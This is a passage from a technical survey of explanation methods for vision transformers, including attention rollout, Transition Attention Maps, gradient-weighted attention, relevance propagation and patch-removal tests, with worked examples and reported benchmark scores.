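Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared the methods on five text-classification datasets by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring the average fall in the predicted class's probability. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five. On Yelp reviews, the probability fell by 0.260 with rollout and 0.383 with raw attention. Flow beat raw attention on four of the five, and multiplying the attention weights by their gradients before computing the flow improved its results on all five. Tracing attention to the input doesn't guarantee a better explanation, even for text.

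### Transition Attention Maps

*Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2021) develops the walk most fully for images, in a method called Transition Attention Maps. The method uses attention weights to carry information down from the final layer, rather than treating them as an explanation in themselves. It then uses gradients to make the map class-specific.

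For ViT-B/16 the procedure is:

1. **Starting state.** Average the heads of layer 12 and take the class token's row, s.
2. **Recursion.** Go down from layer 11. At each layer, replace s with 0.5s + 0.5sA, where A is that layer's attention matrix averaged over its heads.
3. **Early stopping.** Stop before the lowest layers. With a stopping layer of 4, layer 5 is the last one used.
4. **Class weights.** Make 20 copies of the image, from almost black to full brightness. For each copy, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights of layer 12. Average the 20 gradients and set negative values to zero.
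5. **Map.** Multiply each patch's entry in s by its class weight.

Step 4 adapts integrated gradients, a technique that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input image. The average gives a steadier estimate than the gradient at a single point, which can be noisy, or close to zero once the class score has levelled off.

In the three-token example, the starting state is (0, 0.8, 0.2). Multiplying it by the lower layer's matrix gives (0, 0.16, 0.84), and averaging the two states gives (0, 0.48, 0.52). P2 again has a slightly higher score, before any class weights are applied.

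So far, the method differs from rollout only in the top layer, where the walker always follows the class token's attention instead of staying at the class token with probability one half. Rollout's result is the average of (0, 0.48, 0.52) and the class token's lower-layer row with the residual, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Transition Attention Maps leave out the second vector, and with it whatever the class token had collected before the last layer, except to the extent that the class token attends to itself in that layer.

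The class weights can reverse the order. Weights of 0.9 for P1 and 0.3 for P2, for example, would give final scores of 0.43 and 0.16. However, the gradients are for the tokens that the class token attends to in layer 12, while the state describes patches further down the network. The walk attributes much of P1's token to P2, but the method still applies that token's weight to patch P1.

Even so, the maps did well in tests on ViT-B/16. Yuan and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

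| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 50.82 | 21.83 |
| Rollout | 59.47 | 16.57 |
| Class weights without transitions | 57.92 | 15.91 |
| Transition Attention Maps, all layers | 61.92 | 13.08 |
| Transition Attention Maps, stopping layer 4 | 63.23 | 12.77 |

Transition Attention Maps use gradients and rollout doesn't, so the gap between 63.23 and 59.47 isn't a clean test of the two kinds of walk. The third row is a more useful comparison, since applying the class weights to the last-layer row without continuing to lower layers scores 57.92 on insertion. Adding the transitions raises that by 4 points, so the walk contributes something that the gradients don't. Transition Attention Maps also beat Chefer and colleagues' method (60.02 on insertion), although the two nearly tied in a later re-test.

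The walk may not need to follow attention all the way to the input. With a stopping layer of 7, it uses only layers 11 to 8 and scores 62.79 on insertion, slightly better than the 61.92 it scores using every layer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the layers near the input mostly carry common features that contain little information about the class. The stopping layer affects the object outlines more, with a mean IoU of 58.44 for a stopping layer of 7, 63.37 for 4 and 58.54 with no early stopping.

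Small differences between neighbouring settings probably mean little. A stopping layer of 11 should give the same map as no transitions, yet its insertion score is 57.74 instead of 57.92. Yuan's group also chose a stopping layer of 4 using the same tests they report as results. They then kept it for other models, which is a fairer test, and it still beat rollout. On ViT-L/16, which has 24 layers, its insertion score was 62.71, compared with 58.01 for rollout.

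DeiT-B, which has the same layout as ViT-B/16 but was trained differently, was a worse case for rollout. Rollout scored about the same as the raw last row on insertion (25.44 against 25.48) and worse on deletion (26.39 against 21.05). Transition Attention Maps scored 36.95 on insertion and 8.82 on deletion. Whether rollout helps therefore seems to depend on the model's training as well as its architecture.

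### Walks within a single attention matrix

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, also treat attention as a Markov chain, but their walker stays in one layer and uses the same attention matrix for every step. The first step from a token gives that token's ordinary attention row. The second adds indirect attention, which is what the attended tokens themselves attend to.

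For the class token in the lower layer of the example, the first step gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and the second gives (0.04, 0.16, 0.80). If the walk continues, the distribution converges to a steady state of (0, 0, 1), because P2 attends only to itself and a walker that reaches it can never leave. Erel and colleagues call the steady state TokenRank, after PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by following links. As in PageRank, they can add a small chance of jumping to a random token, which guarantees exactly one steady state.

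In rollout, each step of the walk corresponds to a layer that the network runs, so the route from the class token to the input is at least a possible route for information. TokenRank measures which tokens are central within a single attention matrix. Its walk applies the same matrix at every step, but the network applies that matrix only once, so steps after the first don't correspond to any part of the network's computation. Erel's group accept this and present their method as a way to study individual attention matrices rather than to explain an output in terms of the input.

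The residual connection also changes the result of a walk across layers, because the number of steps is fixed. Without it, the three-token example would give (0, 0.16, 0.84) instead of (0.30, 0.34, 0.36). In a walk within one matrix, replacing A with 0.5A + 0.5I slows the walk, because the walker stays put half the time, but doesn't change the steady state.

To test TokenRank, Erel and colleagues masked the most important tokens in each attention head and measured how fast classification accuracy fell on 5,000 ImageNet images. They masked only the first half of the layers and never the class token, since otherwise accuracy collapsed too quickly to compare anything. The scores are areas under the accuracy curve, relative to the unmasked model's accuracy, so lower is better:

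| Order of masking | Supervised ViT | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Class token's row | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank ranks first in every column, but for supervised models it is only 0.01 better than adding up the attention each token receives, which takes a single step. The gain is clearer for DINOv2, a later model in the DINO family. Like raw attention, TokenRank isn't class-specific. The test shows which tokens a head depends on in the early layers, where each token may already combine content from several patches.

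### What the walk leaves out

A walk across layers keeps the attention weights and discards most of the rest of the network. In the three-token example, the main result, that rollout reverses the raw map's order, depends on the fair coin, which gives the residual a 50% share. If that share is a little over 53%, P1 overtakes P2 and the reversal disappears. At 80%, the rollout is (0.67, 0.20, 0.13), with P1 well ahead of P2.

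The residual's share need not be half in a trained network. It depends on how long the vectors from attention are compared with the vectors already there, and this can differ between layers and tokens. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, criticise earlier methods for giving attention and the residual equal influence.

Their main complaint is that attention weights ignore what the value and output matrices do to each token, a problem Kobayashi and colleagues had measured in BERT. Wu and colleagues therefore adjust each weight by the ratio of the transformed vector's length to the original's and by how similar their directions are. They also include the MLP, as a step in which each token attends only to itself, and report better segmentation and perturbation results than earlier methods. Length and direction are still rough summaries, since a vector can turn sharply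 and still carry the information the next layer needs.

Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow*, reach a similar conclusion. Their method, InFlow, combines the transition matrices with the patch embeddings because they found that the matrices alone don't explain enough of what the model does. It has separate rules for components in series, for paths that split and for paths that rejoin, as they do around a residual connection. On ImageNet, with three models, it beat six other methods by up to 18% on insertion, deletion and two related measures. The typical gain was smaller, but the result suggests that much of the information missing from the matrices is in the patch embeddings.

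Chefer and colleagues object to the assumption that attention combines linearly from layer to layer. Rollout treats the weights as fixed proportions, but in the network they depend on the tokens. Patch P2 could change the content of P1's token in the lower layer, which would change how much the class token attends to P1 in the upper layer. Multiplying the matrices doesn't capture this influence on the prediction. The MLPs aren't linear either, so even with fixed attention weights, the combined effect of two patches needn't equal the sum of their separate effects.

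Rollout also omits the sign of a contribution. Probabilities can't be negative, so evidence against a class counts the same as evidence for it. In the example, 0.16 of P2's 0.36 came through P1's token and 0.20 by the other two routes. If the value matrices and MLPs reversed the effect on the class score along the route through P1, the net contribution would be 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, but rollout would still give 0.36. Chefer and colleagues point to this as one way for irrelevant patches to get high scores.

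Multiplying many matrices creates a further problem, because the rows of the product tend to become alike. The Dobrushin coefficient measures this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two most different rows, so it is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. In the example, the most different rows of the lower layer's Â are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1), which gives 0.8. The coefficient of a product can't exceed the product of the coefficients, so twelve layers like this one would have a coefficient of at most 0.07, and the walker's final position would depend very little on where it started.

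Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, show that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. They note that this alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything. In their transformers, which predicted people's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, rollout's ranking of all the variables agreed only weakly with a gradient-based ranking. They recommend rollout for diagnosing how attention spreads, and explicitly not as a faithful attribution for the whole model.

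In *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Rola (2026) found near-complete convergence in the 24-layer DINOv2-L, with a coefficient of 0.0022 after averaging its rollouts over 512 images. If attention alone determined the tokens, they would all end up nearly the same. But DINOv2-L's patch tokens are distinct enough to work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth. So Rola concludes that whatever keeps them apart must be in the parts that rollout omits: the value matrices, the MLPs, the normalisation and the learned factors by which DINOv2 scales each layer's output before adding it to the residual.

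Something similar happens in text. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollouts for six language models in which most of the weight falls on a few unimportant tokens, and the patterns for different sentences are hard to tell apart.

Even a perfect account of how attention moves content would not depend on the class being explained. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, compared each method's maps for the predicted class and the strongest competing class. Rollout's class sensitivity was 0.000 for all four sizes of vision transformer. Weighting the heads by their gradients before the rollout also gave 0.000, so adding some gradient information isn't necessarily enough to make the maps class-specific. Chefer and colleagues keep the multiplication across layers but replace the plain attention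 weights with ones that depend on the class.

Jo and colleagues instead bias the walk toward patches that score highly for the chosen class. They score the patches with Grad-CAM, a gradient method originally designed for convolutional networks, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. They then multiply each entry of A + I by the scores of the two tokens it connects and rescale the rows to sum to 1. The class token always has a score of 1. A walker cannot enter the patch with a score of 0. Compared with rollout on ViT-B, their method raised insertion from 0.654 to 0.755 and lowered deletion from 0.397 to 0.249. On ViT-Tiny, the smallest model, it did slightly worse than rollout on both.

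## Weighting attention by its effect on the class score

Rollout traces attention the same way for every class. Many methods instead treat an attention link as evidence for a class only to the extent that it changes that class's score. If the "zebra" score would be the same whether or not the class token attended to a certain patch, that link adds nothing to the "zebra" map, however large its attention weight.

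Gradients give a quick estimate of how removing an attention weight would change the class score. Let a be an attention weight and g the derivative of the class score with respect to a. Setting a to zero would lower the score by about a × g, and by exactly that amount if the score were a linear function of a. A negative product means that the link lowers the class score.

The product also accounts for the value vectors, which a raw attention map leaves out. In the earlier example, patch A had a weight of 0.8 and a tiny value vector, while patch B had a weight of 0.2 and a large one. The gradients of the "elephant" score with respect to these weights are 0.05 and 5, so the products are 0.04 and 1, exactly the amounts the patches add to that score. For the "zebra" score, both products are 0.

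### Multiplying attention by its gradient

The simplest way to turn these products into a map dates from 2021 and comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They designed it mainly for models that combine images with text, but it also works on an ordinary vision transformer. The steps for each layer are:

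1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight in every head.
2. Multiply each weight by its gradient and set negative products to zero.
3. Average the results over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix I for the residual connection, as in rollout.

The method then multiplies the layers' matrices together and takes the class token's row:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

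R = (I + Ā₁₂)(I + Ā₁₁) … (I + Ā₁)

∇A contains the gradients, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero.

Here is step 2 and step 3 for a class token that reads from two patches through two heads:

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head 1: gradient | −0.5 | 1 |
| Head 1: product | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Head 2: attention | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Head 2: gradient | 0.5 | 1 |
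| Head 2: product | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average attention | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average of positive products | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Raw attention ranks P1 first because head 1 attends to it strongly. But that attention lowers the class score, so the rule discards it, and P2 gets four times the score of P1.

### The original method and its relevance scores

This rule simplifies the one in Chefer and colleagues' earlier paper, which multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. The relevance scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP assigns a fixed amount of relevance to the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's output of 4 is the sum of 3 from one input and 1 from another, the first input receives three quarters of the neuron's relevance. The total should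 stay the same in every layer, a property called conservation, so that each score is a share of the output.

LRP's usual rule assumes that activations are never negative. Vision transformers use GELU, an activation function that can produce negative values, so Chefer and colleagues pass relevance back only where an input multiplied by its weight is positive.

Two other operations need special treatment because they combine two computed quantities, rather than an input and fixed weights as an ordinary layer does. Matrix multiplication, as in AV, does not conserve total relevance under the standard formula. If 2 × 3 = 6 has a relevance of 1, the formula gives the full 1 to each factor, and the total doubles. Residual additions conserve the total, but the individual scores can become very large when the two inputs nearly cancel. If 1,000 + (−999) = 1 has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive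 1,000 and −999.

Chefer and colleagues fix both problems with one normalisation. They rescale the relevance of the two inputs so that it adds up to the relevance that came in, with each input's share proportional to the absolute size of its total before rescaling. In the multiplication, each factor now gets 0.5. In the addition, the inputs get 1,000/1,999 and 999/1,999, or about 0.5 each. This keeps the numbers stable, but the −999 now has positive relevance even though it lowered the sum.

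For ViT-B/16, the full procedure is:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0, and propagate this back to every attention matrix.
2. Compute the gradients of the class score for the same matrices.
3. In each layer, multiply gradient by relevance, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add I.
4. Multiply the 12 matrices and take the class token's row.

The paper numbers its blocks from the output, so its block 1 is layer 12. Its formula starts with block 1 and therefore has the same order as the product above.

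Chefer and colleagues found that dropping the relevance scores made little difference on ViT-B. The relevance rule did slightly better on positive perturbation (17.03 against 17.32, lower is better), and the simple rule did slightly better on negative perturbation (54.61 against 54.16, higher is better). They concluded that LRP was unnecessary. Removing it also saves a lot of work, because LRP needs a custom implementation of every layer in the network. In a later comparison by Wu and colleagues on DeiT, the simple rule had a clearer advantage on positive perturbation, scoring 15.88 against 19.00.

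Theory also suggests that little is lost by leaving out the relevance scores. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that multiplying relevance by a gradient gives something closer to squared relevance than to relevance in the usual sense. The normalisation conserves total relevance through the layers, but step 3 breaks that conservation, so the final map doesn't divide up the class score.

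### Where the improvement came from

These are the 2021 results for ViT-B on ImageNet, in percent:

| Map | Mean IoU (higher is better) | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Gradient × relevance, last layer | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |

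Weighting the last layer raises mean IoU by 13.6 points over raw attention, and multiplying over all the layers adds only another 2 points. Similarly, the weighting accounts for 6 of the 7 points gained in positive perturbation. But the choice of layer matters a lot. Applying the same weighting only to layer 2 gave a mean IoU of 39.06, well below raw attention in the last layer.

The gradients make the map class-specific. Chefer and colleagues found that LRP alone gives practically the same map for every class. Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one improved their full method's positive perturbation score from 17.03 to 16.04 (lower is better), while the score for LRP alone stayed at 41.9.

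Grad-CAM, which also uses gradients, did badly in the same comparison, scoring 34.06 on positive perturbation. That score is for one version of Grad-CAM, and there is more than one way to transfer the method from convolutional networks to transformers. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the class token's row in the last attention layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies it at several places in ViT-B/16 with two ways of weighting by gradients, and the maps change substantially with both choices.

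Multiplying the weighted matrices over layers adds little because their entries are typically small, which Chefer and colleagues attribute to small gradients. Suppose the class token's weighted link to P1 is 0.01, and P1's weighted link to P2 in the layer below is also 0.01. P1 then gets 0.01, but P2 gets only 0.0001 through P1. With entries of that size, the map is close to a plain sum of the class token's weighted rows over the layers, and whatever P1's token had picked up from P2 is credited almost entirely to P1. The method makes attention class-specific, but it loses most of the tracing across layers that rollout was meant to provide.

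In *Attention Guided CAM*, Leem and Seo (2024) present AGCAM, which multiplies the class token's attention row in every layer and head by the positive part of the gradient and explicitly sums the results. They argue that residual connections link the classifier directly to the class token's attention in each layer, so each layer can contribute separately. Jo and colleagues object that methods of this kind aren't constrained to follow how attention passes information from token to token. That's true, but by the arithmetic above it may be nearly as true of methods that multiply attention across layers.

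AGCAM also replaces softmax with a sigmoid, a function that converts each attention score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Leem and Seo attribute isolated bright spots on plain backgrounds to softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under softmax but 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 under a sigmoid, so the map is much flatter. However, the product no longer estimates the effect of cutting a link, because the model used the softmax weights.

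Some localisation tests favour flatter maps. *What Helps---and What Hurts* rescales each map from 0 to 1 and counts everything above 0.5 as object. On ImageNet, AGCAM's IoU was 0.52 and the relevance rule's was 0.20. The relevance rule's maps had a few strong peaks, so little else passed the threshold. Yet 91% of the area it marked was on the object, compared with 83% for AGCAM. Their faithfulness scores were much closer, at 0.369 for AGCAM and 0.340 for the relevance rule.

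### Repairing the weights and the gradients

Several later methods keep the basic idea and correct a particular part of the calculation. One is TokenTM, Wu and colleagues' adjustment of the attention weights for changes in each token's length and direction. It multiplies the attention paid to token j by

(length after ÷ length before) × exp(cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ)

where cⱼ is the cosine similarity between the token's vector before and after the value and output matrices. The result then goes through the same steps as in the simple rule, with an extra matrix for each MLP.

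On DeiT, TokenTM reached a mean IoU of 64.22, compared with 61.56 for the simple rule and 61.02 for the relevance rule. Its lead on positive perturbation was only 0.13 points. In a separate test on ViT-B, adding the length and direction factors raised mean IoU from 58.34 to 60.29. The gains may be modest partly because the gradient already reflects the length of the transformed vector, as the example with patches A and B showed, so TokenTM counts that length twice.

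The ViT-B tests also confirm that the last layers matter most. TokenTM's mean IoU was 42.99 with only the lowest three layers, 51.11 with the lowest nine and 60.29 with all twelve.

AttnLRP goes in the opposite direction. It keeps relevance propagation, drops the gradient weighting and the multiplication of attention matrices, and follows relevance through every operation down to the pixels. The main difficulty is softmax. Achtibat and colleagues approximate it by a straight line at the current scores, which leads to this rule:

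relevance of score i = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣR)

xᵢ is the attention score before softmax, sᵢ the weight after it, Rᵢ the relevance that arrives at that weight and ΣR the total that arrives at all of them. Take scores of 2, 1 and 0 again, and suppose all the relevance, 1 in total, arrives at the first weight. The first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.67) = 0.67 and the second gets 1 × (0 − 0.24) = −0.24, because raising the second score would take weight away from the first. The third gets 0.

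The three values add up to 0.42. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.58 to a hidden constant, because softmax gives every token a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero. They report that most earlier rules, which divided the full amount among the scores, can become numerically unstable.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, put the blame on the gradients. In a classical convolutional network, one can multiply every input and every constant (bias) term by its gradient, add up the products and get exactly the network's output. In a transformer this fails in two ways:

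- **Multiplication counts twice.** Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Adding up input times gradient through both factors gives twice the output, the same doubling that Chefer and colleagues met with relevance.
- **Normalisation counts for nothing.** Layer normalisation divides a token's vector by a measure of its own spread. Making the vector 10% longer leaves the result unchanged, so the sum of input times gradient is practically zero, even though the classifier depends on what the vector contains.

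LibraGrad leaves the model's predictions alone and changes only the backward calculation. It treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants. Mehri and colleagues applied this repair to a range of methods, including FullGrad+, a general-purpose method that adds up input times gradient over all the layers. Their deletion score measures how much accuracy the model loses when the highest-ranked patches go first, so here higher is better:

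| Method | ViT-B | ViT-B, repaired | EVA2-S | EVA2-S, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.5 | – | 21.2 | – |
| Rollout | 35.4 | – | 41.1 | – |
| Raw attention | 44.6 | – | 50.8 | – |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | – | 63.5 | – |
| TokenTM | 56.8 | 59.1 | 44.7 | 46.0 |
| Simple rule | 58.2 | 61.6 | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 | 48.0 | 71.7 |

On ViT-B, the simple rule beats AttnLRP by almost 20 points and also beats TokenTM. On EVA2-S, a newer vision transformer, AttnLRP is far ahead and the simple rule does worse than raw attention, so a ranking from ViT-B doesn't carry over to other vision transformers. The simple rule can't run on SigLIP, another model in the study, which has no class token.

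The repair helps FullGrad+ most. Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need specialised explanation methods once the gradients are repaired. The simple rule gains only 1.4 points on EVA2-S, so unbalanced gradients can't be its main problem there. For FullGrad+ on the same model, the correction to layer normalisation matters most. The score falls from 71.7 to 49.9 without it, and to 65.2 without the correction to attention.

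Adding up to the output is a weak guarantee, because a map that assigned the whole class score to the top-left patch would also add up. LibraGrad also treats attention weights as constants, so it gives a patch no credit for changing where other tokens attend. Chefer and colleagues criticised much the same simplification in rollout.

### Evidence against the class

Both of Chefer and colleagues' rules set negative products to zero. In the example with two heads, P1 has products of −0.4 and 0.2. There are at least three ways to combine them with those of P2:

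| Treatment of the products | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only positive ones | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Keep the signs | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ignore the signs | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Keeping only positive products gives P1 some credit even though its links lower the class score overall. Achtibat and colleagues criticise the simple rule for leaving out this counteracting evidence.

*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) compared all three on ViT-B. When only positive products were kept, a map for one animal often gave some credit to another animal in the picture. Keeping the signs made the second animal's values negative and reduced the background noise. Maps that ignored the signs couldn't tell the classes apart at all.

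*GMAR* (2025) gives each head one weight based on the total size of its gradients, then runs a rollout. In the two-head example, both heads' gradients have the same total size, so the heads get equal weights and the map is the same as average attention, with P1 ranked highest. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, GMAR improved on plain rollout, from 12.17 to 10.62 on deletion and from 11.97 to 12.15 on insertion. But because it uses only the size of the gradients, it can't account for cases where a head's attention to a patch counts against the class.

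Cui and colleagues found that signed maps failed to cover the object in photographs with only one class. They suggest that all 1,000 class scores then depend on the same region, so there is no competing region for the negative values to fall on. To fix this, they attached a picture of another animal, such as a zebra, and explained the combined image. This produced fuller maps, but the model would never have received such an image in use.

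A more useful variation explains the difference between two class scores. One test photograph of a bald eagle had the ImageNet label "kite", while the model classified it as "bald eagle". When Cui and colleagues mapped the difference between the two scores, the bird's white head counted as evidence for "kite". This puzzled them until they looked through the training images and found many bald eagles labelled "kite". The other methods they tried on the photograph showed no sign of this.

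*What Helps---and What Hurts* describes a method called BiCAM that keeps the signs. In each layer and head, it multiplies the class token's attention to a patch, the patch's value vector, and the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output. By the chain rule, the product of the last two is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, so BiCAM is nearly the simple rule without the clipping. But it softens the attention weights slightly and adds the last eight layers instead of multiplying all twelve. Adding suits signed values better, since two negative entries would multiply to a positive one.

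As before, faithfulness is the difference between the two removal tests:

| | Rollout | Relevance rule | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: least important first (higher is better) | 0.474 | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.548 |
| ImageNet: most important first (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| ImageNet: faithfulness | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| PASCAL VOC, two classes: faithfulness | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |

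On ImageNet, BiCAM is slightly worse than AGCAM at finding the most important patches. Its lead comes entirely from the bottom of the ranking. One would expect negative values to help there, because clipping sets harmful links to zero, the same value as irrelevant ones. The advantage is larger on photographs with two classes, where the second object provides evidence against the class being explained.

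BiCAM's settings also favour localisation over faithfulness. On PASCAL VOC, using eight layers instead of all twelve lowers faithfulness slightly, from 0.475 to 0.463, but raises IoU from 0.28 to 0.37. Softening the attention further would have raised faithfulness to 0.490 but lowered IoU to 0.21. Using only the last layer reduces faithfulness to 0.350, so combining layers matters for this method, even though it doesn't multiply them.

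### Small changes and removed patches

All of these methods use gradients or other local approximations, but people usually want to claim that the model would have been less confident without a given patch. *What Helps---and What Hurts* states that its negative values describe infinitesimal changes and don't show what would happen if the patch were absent.

When the class score levels off, an attention weight times its gradient can differ a lot from the drop in score when that weight is set to zero. Suppose the score depends on an attention weight a as 1 − (1 − a)⁴, and a is 0.8. The slope there is only 0.032, so weight times gradient gives 0.026, but setting a to zero would lower the score from 0.998 to 0. A patch can therefore look irrelevant because it provides more than enough evidence for the class.

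Because patches compete for attention, the rule can even give a patch credit with the wrong sign. Suppose the class score depends only on head 2 from the example and equals 0.5 times the weight on P1 plus 1 times the weight on P2. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.8, and the rule credits P1 with 0.2 of it. If P1's token is removed, softmax puts the full weight on P2 and the score rises to 1, so P1 has positive credit even though the score is higher without it. The error arises because the gradient is calculated as if each attention weight could change alone. Curvature plays no part, since the score is linear in the weights. AttnLRP's softmax rule accounts for this competition, whereas LibraGrad removes it from the calculation by holding the weights constant.

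Cutting the class token's link to P1 in layer 12 also removes less than deleting the patch would, because it leaves in place all the information that other tokens received from P1 in layers 1 to 11.

Averaging gradients along a path from a blank image, as Transition Attention Maps do, should help with scores that level off, but it isn't reliable in practice. On ViT-B, Mehri and colleagues measured a deletion score of 35.4 for integrated gradients with 50 steps, hardly better than the 34.4 for input times a single gradient. Relevance propagation has the same problem, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how its results differ from those of removing one input at a time.

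Still, the gradient-weighted maps beat rollout in most of these removal tests, so their rankings do contain information about the effect of removing patches. Cui and colleagues also found some support for the signs of the scores. They attached a zebra to each of 5,000 test images and removed the lowest-scoring patches first. With signed scores, the zebra was removed first, and accuracy on the original class initially rose. But a large rival object is an easy case, and like any deletion test, this one supports the ranking of the patches, not their individual scores.

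## Removing patches and measuring the change in the prediction

Attention maps, rollout and gradients all rely on numbers that the network computes from the complete image. People who favour removal methods argue that these numbers can't show what a decision was based on, because that depends on what the model would have predicted without part of the image. To find out, they say, one has to remove that part and run the model again. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* takes the view that transformers are no different from other models in this respect, so methods that explain other models by withholding inputs should work for them too.

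Two features of transformers make removal easier. Self-attention accepts any number of tokens, so a patch can be dropped outright. The network's embeddings can also help identify which patches belong together and might be worth removing as a group.

The effect of an intervention depends on where in the network it is made. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. The experimenters copied one object's token vectors from the middle layers of a run on a one-object image into a run on a two-object image. The count fell from 2 to 1, even though that object was in both images, so by the middle layers its tokens evidently carried information about the rest of the picture. To measure the effect of a patch rather than of a token, one therefore has to remove the patch before the first layer.

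### Removing one patch at a time

The simplest scheme is leave-one-out. A patch's score is the class probability for the full image minus the probability without that patch, so ViT-B/16 needs 197 runs per image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* uses this method to find models that rely on the wrong cues. The study compared the average influence of patches outside and inside the object's bounding box, using ImageNet photographs that three versions of ViT-B/16 all classified correctly. The ratio of outside to inside influence averaged 0.54 for a supervised model, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. In some photographs, the most influential patches covered a watermark.

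Leave-one-out fails when the image contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose the model gives the class a probability of 0.9 with patch a alone, patch b alone, or both together. Removing either patch leaves the probability at 0.9, so both score 0, although the prediction depends entirely on them.

This situation is called overdetermination, and *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) found it often in ViT-B/16. For 20.95% of ImageNet's validation images, the class probability averaged above 0.9 across all masked versions of the image. The ViT Shapley results in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* also suggest overdetermination. On ImageNette, where the objects are large, leave-one-out scored 0.917 on deletion (lower is better), hardly better than the 0.951 of a random order.

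The usual remedy is to remove many patches at once, in many combinations. But the removal method matters more as more of the image is removed.

### Painting over a patch or dropping its token

Most image models need a value for every pixel, so experimenters paint removed regions black, grey or some other colour. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out random patches shifted the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because the black squares themselves acted as evidence. In one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 gave a wrong class whichever region they blacked out. When they instead dropped the same patches' tokens from a small vision transformer, it either kept "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug", a reasonable guess.

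Grey filler is no more neutral than black, since Jain and colleagues got similar results for ResNet-50 with the dataset's mean colour and with random colours. Blurring caused less bias, but it doesn't remove the evidence, because people could still roughly recognise the class in a completely blurred image. The filler also affected the explanations. The researchers tested eight filler colours with LIME, which switches regions off in random combinations and fits a linear model to the results. For ResNet-50, the top patches under any two colours agreed little more than random selections would.

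Most of this evidence concerns convolutional networks. Vision transformers handle blacked-out patches much better, though Jain's group found that dropping tokens worked better still. The goldfish example from Xie and colleagues shows that blacked-out patches can still mislead ViT-B/16. One of their masks blacked out the fish and kept the background, but the model still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, presumably because the black region had the outline of a fish. Adding faint noise to the blacked-out pixels cut the probability to 0.005. The same noise on the original photograph left it at 0.991, so the noise itself had little effect. Without that check, a removal method would have given the background a nearly perfect score.

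To drop a patch properly, one computes all 196 patch tokens, adds their position embeddings, and only then deletes the unwanted tokens. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. Attention masking has the same effect without changing the number of tokens, which is convenient when processing images in batches. In every layer and head, it replaces each attention score for a removed token with a very large negative number before the softmax. Take scores of 2, 1 and 0 and mask the first:

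| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Masked before softmax | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Set to zero after softmax | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

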